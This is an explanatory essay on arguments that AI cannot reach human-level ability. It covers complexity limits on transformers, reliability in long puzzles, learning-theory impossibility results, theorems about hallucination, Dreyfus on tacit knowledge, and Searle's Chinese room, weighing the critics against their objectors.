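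Some tasks may require a language model to write out many intermediate steps. One is applying the same lookup table repeatedly, as in finding a person's manager, then the manager's manager, and so on. According to *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), a single layer with H attention heads, d numbers per token and p bits per number needs at least about √(n/(Hdp)) written steps when the table has n entries. With 100 heads, 10,000 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, and ignoring a constant factor, this minimum exceeds one step only when the table has more than 16 million entries. Real models also have many layers, so we can conclude little about them from this theorem.

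### External memory

A model that can read only a limited amount of text is still restricted, because it has a finite number of possible inputs and therefore a fixed memory, like any physical computer. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) removed this restriction by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that can grow without limit.

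Schuurmans used the model to run a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The memory holds the tape, the position of the head and a prompt for each state. At each step, simple software inserts the symbol under the head into the current prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the software records these. Schuurmans only had to check that the model's output was correct for each of the 30 combinations of state and symbol. He did not change the model's parameters.

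*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the software did part of the computing. The paper shows that a model can compute without that software by reading a short window that moves along a growing text and adding its output to the end, so that the text serves as the tape. The system needs 2,027 rules on an alphabet of 262 symbols.

A model used in this way can run any algorithm, and the halting theorem applies to it as it does to every other computer. Anyone who says it can't run a particular algorithm must therefore mean that it would make mistakes, need too many resources or fail to find the right method.

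### Hallucination Stations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) counted operations instead of rounds and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They estimated that a transformer performs about N² × d operations on a text of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the text is about. The Llama model they used performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

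They argued that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task whose difficulty grows at least as fast as n³, where n is less than N, any language model or agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". To support this, they cited the theorem that computers can solve more problems when given more time. They concluded that one agent can't reliably check another's work either, because checking can be harder than the task. Without a faster method, for example, confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest would require comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others.

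The main weakness of the argument is that N² × d is the work for a single pass. A model that writes more tokens does more passes, and the results of Merrill and Sabharwal imply that a transformer can run an n³-step algorithm by writing about n³ tokens, though this may be very slow. A model could also decline to answer, which would not be a hallucination.

Their examples are weak too. One is multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers), which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, and a single pass has more than enough operations to multiply them.

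A method from 1962 finds the shortest route through the 20 cities by storing the best way through each subset of them. It takes about 400 million steps, less than 1 per cent of what the Llama model did for 17 tokens. An agent could check the route by writing and running a program that uses this method, without doing the arithmetic itself. The problem becomes hard again with thousands of cities, but people have the same difficulty.

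Sikka and Sikka doubted that longer reasoning would help, because each pass remains limited and the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. The limit on each pass matters little if the model can divide the task into small enough steps, and a single step of a Turing machine takes very little computation. The token budget is a real constraint, but it has grown. The Anthropic model that refuted the exponential time hypothesis wrote 14 million tokens. Sikka and Sikka also accepted that several models working together can do more than one, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem about every agent built on a language model.

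### Multiplication and puzzles

In experiments, language models have failed abruptly as tasks got longer, and some researchers have taken this as evidence of a limit in the models' design. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. It got 59 per cent of the products right when both numbers had three digits, but hardly any when both had four. Across tasks, its accuracy fell as the chain of dependent steps got longer. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training.

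Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the circuit theorem can't explain this failure. Suitable parameters exist, but training had not found them. A chain of thought was not always enough for models of that period either. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro scored zero on a task that combined several simple operations, even when the prompts showed the intermediate steps.

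The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They used four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write a long chain of thought with similar models that don't. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models were nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed with ten, which take 1,023. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. They also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs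 of travellers, which takes only 11 moves. The paper concluded that reasoning models eventually meet the same "fundamental limitations" as ordinary ones.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test confused reasoning with typing, because the models had to write out every move. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross the river under the rules in a boat that holds three people, yet the models lost marks for failing. The author, Alex Lawsen, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained errors.

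Some of the river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable, but that doesn't explain why the models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved. Output length explains only the failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. At about ten tokens a move, a ten-disk tower needs some 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000, while a fifteen-disk tower needs more than 300,000.

Rare errors that accumulate over many moves may explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of completing 31 moves without error, but only a 36 per cent chance of completing 1,023. On a graph, this can look like a sudden loss of ability even though the model is equally good at every move. Accumulated errors can't explain the failures on the river crossing puzzle, where the models went wrong within a few moves, probably because they had seen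 few examples of it.

### A million moves

If accumulated errors are the problem, correcting each one as it occurs should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. MAKER used a small model that does not write a long chain of thought.

MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which receives the current position and the strategy but not the whole history. MAKER repeats the request for each move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards answers that show signs of confusion, such as excessive length.

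Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). When p is 0.99, a system that takes one vote per move will almost certainly fail within a thousand moves. With k = 3, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 34 per cent. With k = 4, it is about 99 per cent, and each move takes about four votes on average.

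Voting among agents helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes voting as random redundancy, not as a check that determines whether an answer is correct. If most agents misunderstood a move in the same way, more votes would only confirm the mistake.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method because people already know how to divide it into steps and can tell each agent the rule. A short conventional program can produce all the moves in about a second. MAKER therefore shows that a language model can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but not that it could have discovered the procedure. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence that a model can discover a procedure, because nobody gave it instructions for the games.

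### Where the failures came from

The failures have several different causes, and only one of them is the fixed number of layers.

| Failure | Cause |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking swaps in lists of any length without writing | The limit of a single pass, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | The parameters that training produced |
| Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks | Probably errors that accumulate in one long answer, since splitting and voting remove them |
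| Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 scores | The Standard harness, which did not preserve the model's reasoning |
| Taking six pairs across the river in a boat for three | The puzzle, which has no solution |
| Listing every string of k symbols, another of Sikka and Sikka's examples | Computation as such, because the list grows exponentially for any machine or person |

Some claims about the design go well beyond this evidence. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that current neural networks can't produce general intelligence at any scale, partly because they are static function approximators. That last description fits one pass through a trained model, but not a system that writes, rereads its own work and runs programs.

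The limit on a single pass still matters because a model that needs more sequential steps has to write more tokens. Designers can reduce the number of tokens needed by letting a model run the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a model can track swaps in a list of any length if the number of repetitions grows in proportion to log n, whereas the number of written tokens would have to grow faster than log n.

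## Whether human abilities can be programmed or learned

GPT-4's failure at multiplication came from its training, not its design. Similarly, even if some program could reproduce any given human ability, programmers might be unable to write it and training might be unable to find it. Some critics offer mathematical arguments that learning must fail. Others argue that people can't put much of what they know into words, and so can't program it.

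### Learning in a world without patterns

A learning program has to guess about cases it hasn't seen. In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no way of guessing beats any other on average over all possible rules. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one such theorem for learning from examples and another for optimisation, the search for the best of many options.

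Suppose a hidden rule colours each of the numbers 1 to 4 red or blue, and a learner has seen that 1 and 2 are red. Four rules fit what it has seen. The following table shows how many of the two remaining colours each of three learners would get right.

| True colours of 3 and 4 | Learner A guesses red, red | Learner B guesses blue, blue | Learner C guesses red, blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, red | 2 | 0 | 1 |
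| Red, blue | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue, red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, blue | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three do as well as somebody tossing a coin. Faster computers wouldn't help, and neither would replacing the program with a person.

The averages are equal because every row counts equally. If regular rules are more common, so that "red, red" has a probability of 70 per cent and the other rows 10 per cent each, A averages 1.6, C averages 1 and B averages 0.4. The learners can tie even if the rows aren't equally likely, as long as each unseen number is as likely to be red as blue, whatever the learner has seen. In that case, experience wouldn't help anyone predict the colours of unseen numbers.

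A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to expect some rules rather than others. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that a good learner exists for any particular computable rule, and that convolutional networks seem to learn from photographs easily because their bias suits natural images. He adds that whether learning works depends on what our universe is like, so anyone who denies that it can work here needs evidence about our universe. The theorems do show that a learner with no bias can't succeed everywhere, which supports Brooks's point that successful learning systems contain human design.

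### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a very broad bias, a preference for whatever short programs can produce. In simplified form, his method predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s as follows:

1. Take every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far.
2. Give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
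3. Add up the weights of the programs that continue with 0 and of those that continue with 1, and predict the symbol with the larger total.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101, and only two programs fit it. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01010101 followed by endless 1s. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the method predicts 0.

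If a 20-bit program produces the sequence, the method makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence continues. With a suitable encoding, the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The 20-bit program is never eliminated, so its weight of 2⁻²⁰ always remains and the total can halve at most 20 times.

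No computer can run this method. Some programs print the first eight symbols and then run forever without printing a ninth. Leaving these programs out would require solving the halting problem.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent, AIXI, that acts as well as predicts. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weights them as Solomonoff's method does, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff's method. AIXI's definition fits in one line of mathematics, but no computer could be fast enough to run it, whereas McCarthy thought that only the right program was missing.

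Hutter also described a computable version, which considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. It needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each action, which is far too slow to be practical even when l is 100. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others built a practical approximation that considers far fewer possible worlds, and it learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man.

Even the ideal agent, AIXI, depends on a good bias, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language, AIXI can give a high probability to worlds in which any departure from a fixed routine ends all reward. It then never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

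### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short computable method can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, so none comes close to Solomonoff's method. Given any computable predictor, a programmer can write a second program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the second program outputs 101010 and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, although a different one would soon learn this sequence.

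The second program consists of the predictor plus a few lines. The complexity of a sequence here means the length of the shortest program that produces it, so the sequence the predictor fails to learn is hardly more complex than the predictor. Any predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. This holds even with unlimited time and data. Random guesses don't help much, because the second program can choose whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

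Legg also proved that a predictor of roughly n bits is enough. His construction has built into it the number of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences, and no algorithm can compute this number for every n. He found that Gödel's theorem is a further obstacle because it limits what mathematicians can prove about very powerful predictors.

The theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, but simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 will eventually be right about a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s. There is no obvious reason to expect nature to produce the sequences that defeat a particular predictor. Still, the theorem makes it unlikely that a page of code could predict everything well without information from elsewhere. Language models have such information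 in billions of parameters fitted to human writing, and people get theirs from evolution and upbringing.

### A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

Legg ignored computing time, which is central to an argument by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, but argue that no engineer could recreate it by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

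In a thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are written as strings of 0s and 1s, with up to n digits for a situation. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit K, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and she only has to succeed with some small probability.

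"Slightly" here means by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If n is 100 and d is 3, this margin is one in a million, so if half of all possible behaviours were human-like, a success rate of 50.0001 per cent would be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low so that their proof would also cover any realistic standard.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its data are pairs of a string and a single digit, and the solver knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the digit from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The proof continues:

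1. Suppose that some fast method M can do Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Run M on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the digits as behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh data. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, M can't find one. The score of the best program therefore shows which is true.
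5. M would then give a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem, which most researchers believe is impossible.

The last step assumes that even randomized algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. This assumption is unproved, but it is weaker than the exponential time hypothesis, and the refutations of October 2026 do not affect it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades, including programs for single abilities such as language or perception, will be "decoys" that look human only in undemanding tests. They argue that building the abilities separately wouldn't avoid the problem, because combining them would then be intractable.

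### Which data the proof is about

Step 2 is the weak point of the proof. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data that may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy points out that a method could learn quickly from the first kind of data and fail on the second. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method learns from every possible source of data, which researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

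He shows the mistake by applying the same proof to telling bright pictures from dark ones. The mathematics would be the same, so this task would also be intractable, yet any learning program can do it. The mistake is like calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete.

One possible defence of the proof is that it covers only data that an efficient program could generate, which presumably includes human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows data no person would produce, such as the outputs of functions that cryptographers design to look random. Human chess moves, by contrast, have some pattern because they follow the rules of chess.

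Another possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, including those cryptographic functions, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. With pen and paper they would write down intermediate steps, and a learner that saw those steps might have a much easier task. A learner that didn't see them might have to predict messages encrypted with a secret key, which nobody would expect another person to do.

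Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reports that van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in June 2026, but mentions no answer to Guerzhoy. His objection seems decisive. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn.

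Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail even their very low standard, which is hard to believe. If the situation is a page of English and the behaviour is the next word, a random choice from a dictionary will seldom fit, but a language model's choice usually does. Success on single pages contradicts the claim about existing systems, though not a theorem about how difficulty grows with n.

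Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also argues from evolution. Natural processes produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This doesn't follow, because intractability is about how the time grows as problems get larger, and evolution solved one problem of one size, with a whole planet and billions of years. Dr Ingenia must also learn from recorded human behaviour, which evolution did not do.

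Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable. Their warning that something possible in principle may not be possible in practice remains sound.

### Theorems about false answers

Other theorems concern hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used a construction like the one in the halting proof. They numbered all possible questions and all the models in a list that a program can generate. They then defined the correct answer to question 1 as something model 1 doesn't say, the correct answer to question 2 as something neither of the first two models says, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions.

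These "correct answers" are defined only to differ from the models' outputs, so the theorem implies nothing about questions such as the capital of France. If human thought is computable, the theorem applies to people as well. Under this definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination, because any output other than the correct answer counts as one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, makes a more practical argument about base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where they learn to imitate text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen only once is roughly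 the chance that the next item will be new.

Kalai and colleagues count an honest "I don't know" as acceptable, so their result doesn't apply to every language model. A program that answers from a fixed list of verified facts, and otherwise says it doesn't know, never states a falsehood. They blame the usual tests for discouraging such answers. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

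OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. Abstaining therefore prevented most of the false answers while losing very few correct ones.

### Skills that experts cannot explain

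In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were wrong to assume that intelligent people follow rules about facts. A rule doesn't specify every circumstance in which it applies. If people needed a second rule to tell them when to apply the first, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people instead rely on a background of bodily skills and shared practices to recognize what matters in a situation.

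Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how learners stop relying on rules as they gain skill. A beginning driver changes gear at a set speed. With more practice, the driver also listens to the engine. An expert changes gear without thinking about it, and may drive worse when trying to follow the beginner's rule.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tested whether an expert needs conscious analysis to play chess well. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is evidence that he didn't need conscious analysis to play well, but his brain could have been doing computations he was unaware of. Turing had answered the argument from informality in much the same way.

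Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time. People who built expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from specialists, often found that the specialists couldn't explain what they knew. Some of these systems were still successful. American Scientist mentions XCON, which chose the components for customers' computer orders and by 1986 was saving its owner an estimated $25 million a year.

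### Cyc and tacit knowledge

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as a collection of facts and rules. After 40 years it had 25 million entries. Peter Denning says in *Turing's Mistake* (2026), an essay described by SciTechDaily, that even these did not give expert systems enough common sense to be experts.

Denning attributes the failure to tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully express. He distinguishes five kinds: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, practical skills, and a society's cultural and historical background. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how. Denning concludes that machines can't acquire tacit knowledge, because computers can work only with what somebody has encoded, and nobody knows how to encode this kind of knowledge.

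Learning from examples, however, doesn't require anyone to state a rule. The violinist's pupil learns mostly by listening, trying and being corrected, and a program can do something similar. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays well without search, although nobody wrote rules for how it should judge a position. Denning himself accepts that artificial neural networks may develop a tacit knowledge of their own that people can't read. If so, a computer can contain knowledge that nobody has put into words, and the failure of Cyc is evidence only against writing that knowledge down by hand.

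Denning also says that we can't communicate our practical skills to machines. Several robots have learned skills that nobody could have fully described to them.

| Robot | How it learned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALOHA, a pair of low-cost arms (2023) | About ten minutes of human demonstrations for each task | Opened a sauce cup and slotted in a battery in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts |
| Swift, a racing drone (2023) | Trial and error in a simulator, adjusted with data from real flights | Won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots |
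| Google DeepMind's table tennis robot (2024) | Simulation, adjusted with data from games against people | Won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player |
| Arms controlled by a Physical Intelligence model (2025) | Demonstrations, human corrections and its own practice | Made espresso drinks for 13 hours |

These results contradict the claim that practical skill can't pass from people to machines. They are much weaker evidence about common sense, which involves dealing with unexpected situations. Swift, for instance, flew a track it had practised on. Whether a robot feels anything as it works, or understands what it is doing, is a separate question.

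### Which similarities matter

By 1992 Dreyfus had accepted that neural networks don't need stated rules, but he thought they might generalise in ways no person would, because any set of examples fits many rules. He and his brother told a story, possibly untrue, about a network that learned to pick out photographs of hidden tanks. It failed on new photographs because it had learned to recognise the weather, which differed between the original pictures with tanks and those without.

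This is the problem of inductive bias again. Dreyfus thought that a machine would need something like a human body, with human needs and desires, to share the human sense of which similarities matter.

Language models are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule, and language models learned the same preference from text. GPT-4.5's success in the imitation game would also be surprising if the model regularly misjudged what matters in a conversation. Text records what people with bodies and needs found worth saying, so a model may pick up some of their sense of relevance without having a body.

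Dreyfus may still be right that the human body and upbringing make learning far more efficient. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers train large language models on more than ten trillion tokens. A five-minute conversation also gives a judge little chance to find situations unlike any in the training data.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that any amount of data would be enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* roughly as follows:

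1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough to predict them.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates an earlier argument and stresses that it is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". The paper argues that a computer can only carry out a model, so faster computers are useless without an adequate one. Equations can capture the behaviour of what it calls "logic systems", but complex systems evolve, depend on context and never settle into a fixed range of possible states. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares the best possible emulation of a mind to a weather forecast,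 which matches the real weather only in part.

Landgrebe and Smith particularly emphasise that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases don't show what happens to one case over time. Suppose a gambler's money grows by 50 per cent on heads and shrinks by 40 per cent on tails. The average across many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, but a gambler who gets one head and one tail loses 10 per cent. Past averages can mislead a learning program in the same way. However, a few lines of arithmetic describe this gamble completely, so being non-ergodic doesn't by itself make a system impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith therefore also have to rely on the other features of complex systems.

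Rapaport's main objection to step 3 is that they show at most that no *known* kind of model works. To show that human-level AI is impossible, they would have to prove that nobody can invent a better kind. He also notes that a book they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

He rejects step 1 too. A program can produce the same results as a person by a different method, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways. The program also doesn't need to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. But human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. People are also complex systems, and they deal with other complex systems without predicting them exactly.

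Learning from examples directly challenges their argument, because people train language models without first writing equations for a human brain. They answer, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Language changes, and no collection of text covers every future conversation. But people also learn from a limited sample of past conversations, and they handle new ones imperfectly.

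Landgrebe and Smith called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, so the fluency of recent models is a problem for their argument unless they set a very high standard for mastery. Their argument still gives good reason to doubt that anyone will build an exact emulation of a particular person. They also identify a real risk that learned systems can fail without warning when circumstances stop resembling the training data.

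## Whether processing symbols can amount to understanding

Landgrebe and Smith doubted that any machine would master language. In the Chinese room argument of *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) supposed that a machine had mastered it and concluded that the machine would still understand nothing.

### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People who hear this conclude that he didn't eat the hamburger, although they aren't told so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that it literally understood the story.

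Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch and a third, with rules in English that identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to send back. Unknown to him, the three batches are a script, a story about a hamburger and some questions about the story, and the symbols he sends back are the answers. The rules are so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's, though he understands none of them.

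In this example Searle runs the program and does not understand Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks and so doesn't understand Chinese either. If the people outside also ask him questions in English, his answers will be equally good, but he will know what the words mean.

Searle assumes that the program's answers are perfect, so his argument doesn't imply that a program will fail at conversation, mathematics or anything else. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines and wrote of people that "we are precisely such machines". He rejected what he called strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses programs as tools for studying the mind.

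### The argument as premises

Ten years later, Searle put the argument as three premises and a conclusion in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990).

1. Computer programs are formal. They say what to do with symbols of a given shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about the last election is about the election.
3. Form is not enough by itself for content.
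4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support premise 3, though he also said that at one level the premise is true by definition. David Chalmers parodied the reasoning by arguing that recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Daniel Dennett made the similar point that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. A running program is a physical process, but premise 1 is about programs as texts.

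Searle could answer that a cake gets its crumbliness from flour and butter, and that the same recipe made with sand doesn't produce a cake. He thought programs were like recipes in this way. An engineer could run one on "old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills", so if brains produce minds and beer cans don't, the difference must lie in the material. But this argument assumes that beer cans running the right program would have no mind, which is what his opponents dispute.

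Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which can model digestion in every detail without digesting any pizza. Rapaport points out that some other simulations are the real thing, since a program that composes in the style of Bach really writes music. A simulated calculation likewise gives a real sum. Searle's comparison therefore assumes that understanding is more like digestion than like arithmetic.

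### Who would understand Chinese

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, doing the job of a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book, files and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle found it absurd that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce understanding. He suggested that the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

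McCarthy favoured the systems reply. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he compared the man who has memorised the rules to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. An interpreter needs no information about chess to run a chess program, although both are in the same machine. Similarly, the man's head might hold two minds, only one of which knows Chinese.

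The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains how the philosopher David Cole developed this idea. If the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast, and the opinions they express won't be his. If running the program creates somebody who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle, and we shouldn't expect Searle to understand Chinese too.

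Searle replied that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and he had designed the example to challenge that kind of evidence. His objection is fair, because the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands anything. But Searle had set out to prove that it doesn't, and the man's ignorance can't establish this. A whole often has properties that its parts lack, as when a person understands English although none of their neurons does.

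Searle also objected that the systems reply would imply that minds are everywhere, since even a stomach can be described as processing information. McCarthy had already written that a thermostat can have beliefs. Searle answered that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory is false if it denies this. McCarthy's remark is easier to accept if "belief" is a convenient name for whatever state makes the thermostat turn the heating on than if it means something a person feels sure or anxious about.

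### Robots, simulated brains and other minds

Other critics accepted that the room understands nothing and proposed a better machine. One proposal was to put the computer in a robot with cameras, arms and legs, so that it could see and handle hamburgers. Searle noted that critics who propose this concede that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but to him they are only more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of connection between a camera and a mind, not that every connection would fail.

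Another proposal is to simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but he thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The program copies the pattern in which neurons fire, but he thought what matters is their power to produce mental states.

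Searle expected the same result from a neural network. In 1990 he replaced the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one or more nodes. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had told a similar story in 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary digits to each other for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Searle also pointed out that a machine working step by step can do any computation that a parallel machine can. The argument therefore applies to current language models as much as to Schank's program.

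Some philosophers test Searle's view of simulated brains by imagining that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so your behaviour never changes. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who opposed Searle, said that on Searle's view you would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. There is no obvious moment at which this would happen, and you couldn't mention it if it did. This makes Searle's view uncomfortable but doesn't refute it, because the change might still happen even if nobody could report it.

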